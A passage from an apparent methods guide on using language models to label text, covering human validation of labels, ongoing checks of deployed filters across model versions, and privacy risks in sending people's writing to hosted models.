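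A published audit needs the full procedure because other people will rely on its numbers and can't see the labeling errors that affect them. An audit that compares groups, classifiers, or word lists from before and after retraining needs human labels for each one.

A deployed filter needs the most care because a wrong label can remove a person's post or mark down their job application, whereas a wrong number in an audit can be corrected later. The developer should test matched pairs before launch, check errors for each group, and give people a way to report mistakes. The checks also have to continue after launch, because slang changes and a new model version may label old words differently. Running the human-labelled words through each new version takes little effort and helps detect changes in how the model labels them.

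### Protect the people who wrote the text

A list of single words rarely identifies anyone, although usernames and rare surnames can appear in it. The privacy risk grows when the model or the checkers need to see words in context. A sentence such as "my depression got worse after I left the mosque" contains information about health and religion, both special categories under the GDPR, and sending it to a hosted model shares it with another company.

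Before sending text to a company's language model, a researcher should find out how long the company keeps the text, whether it uses the text for training, and whether the people who wrote it agreed to this use. Public chat websites are usually the worst choice, because many keep conversations and use them to train later models. Removing names helps, but someone can still find the author of a distinctive sentence from a public forum by putting it into a search engine.

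Researchers who run an open model on their own computer don't have to send the text anywhere. Smaller open models may make more errors, so a researcher who switches to one for privacy has to repeat the checks with it. Human checkers should also see only the text they need, which is often one sentence rather than the whole post.
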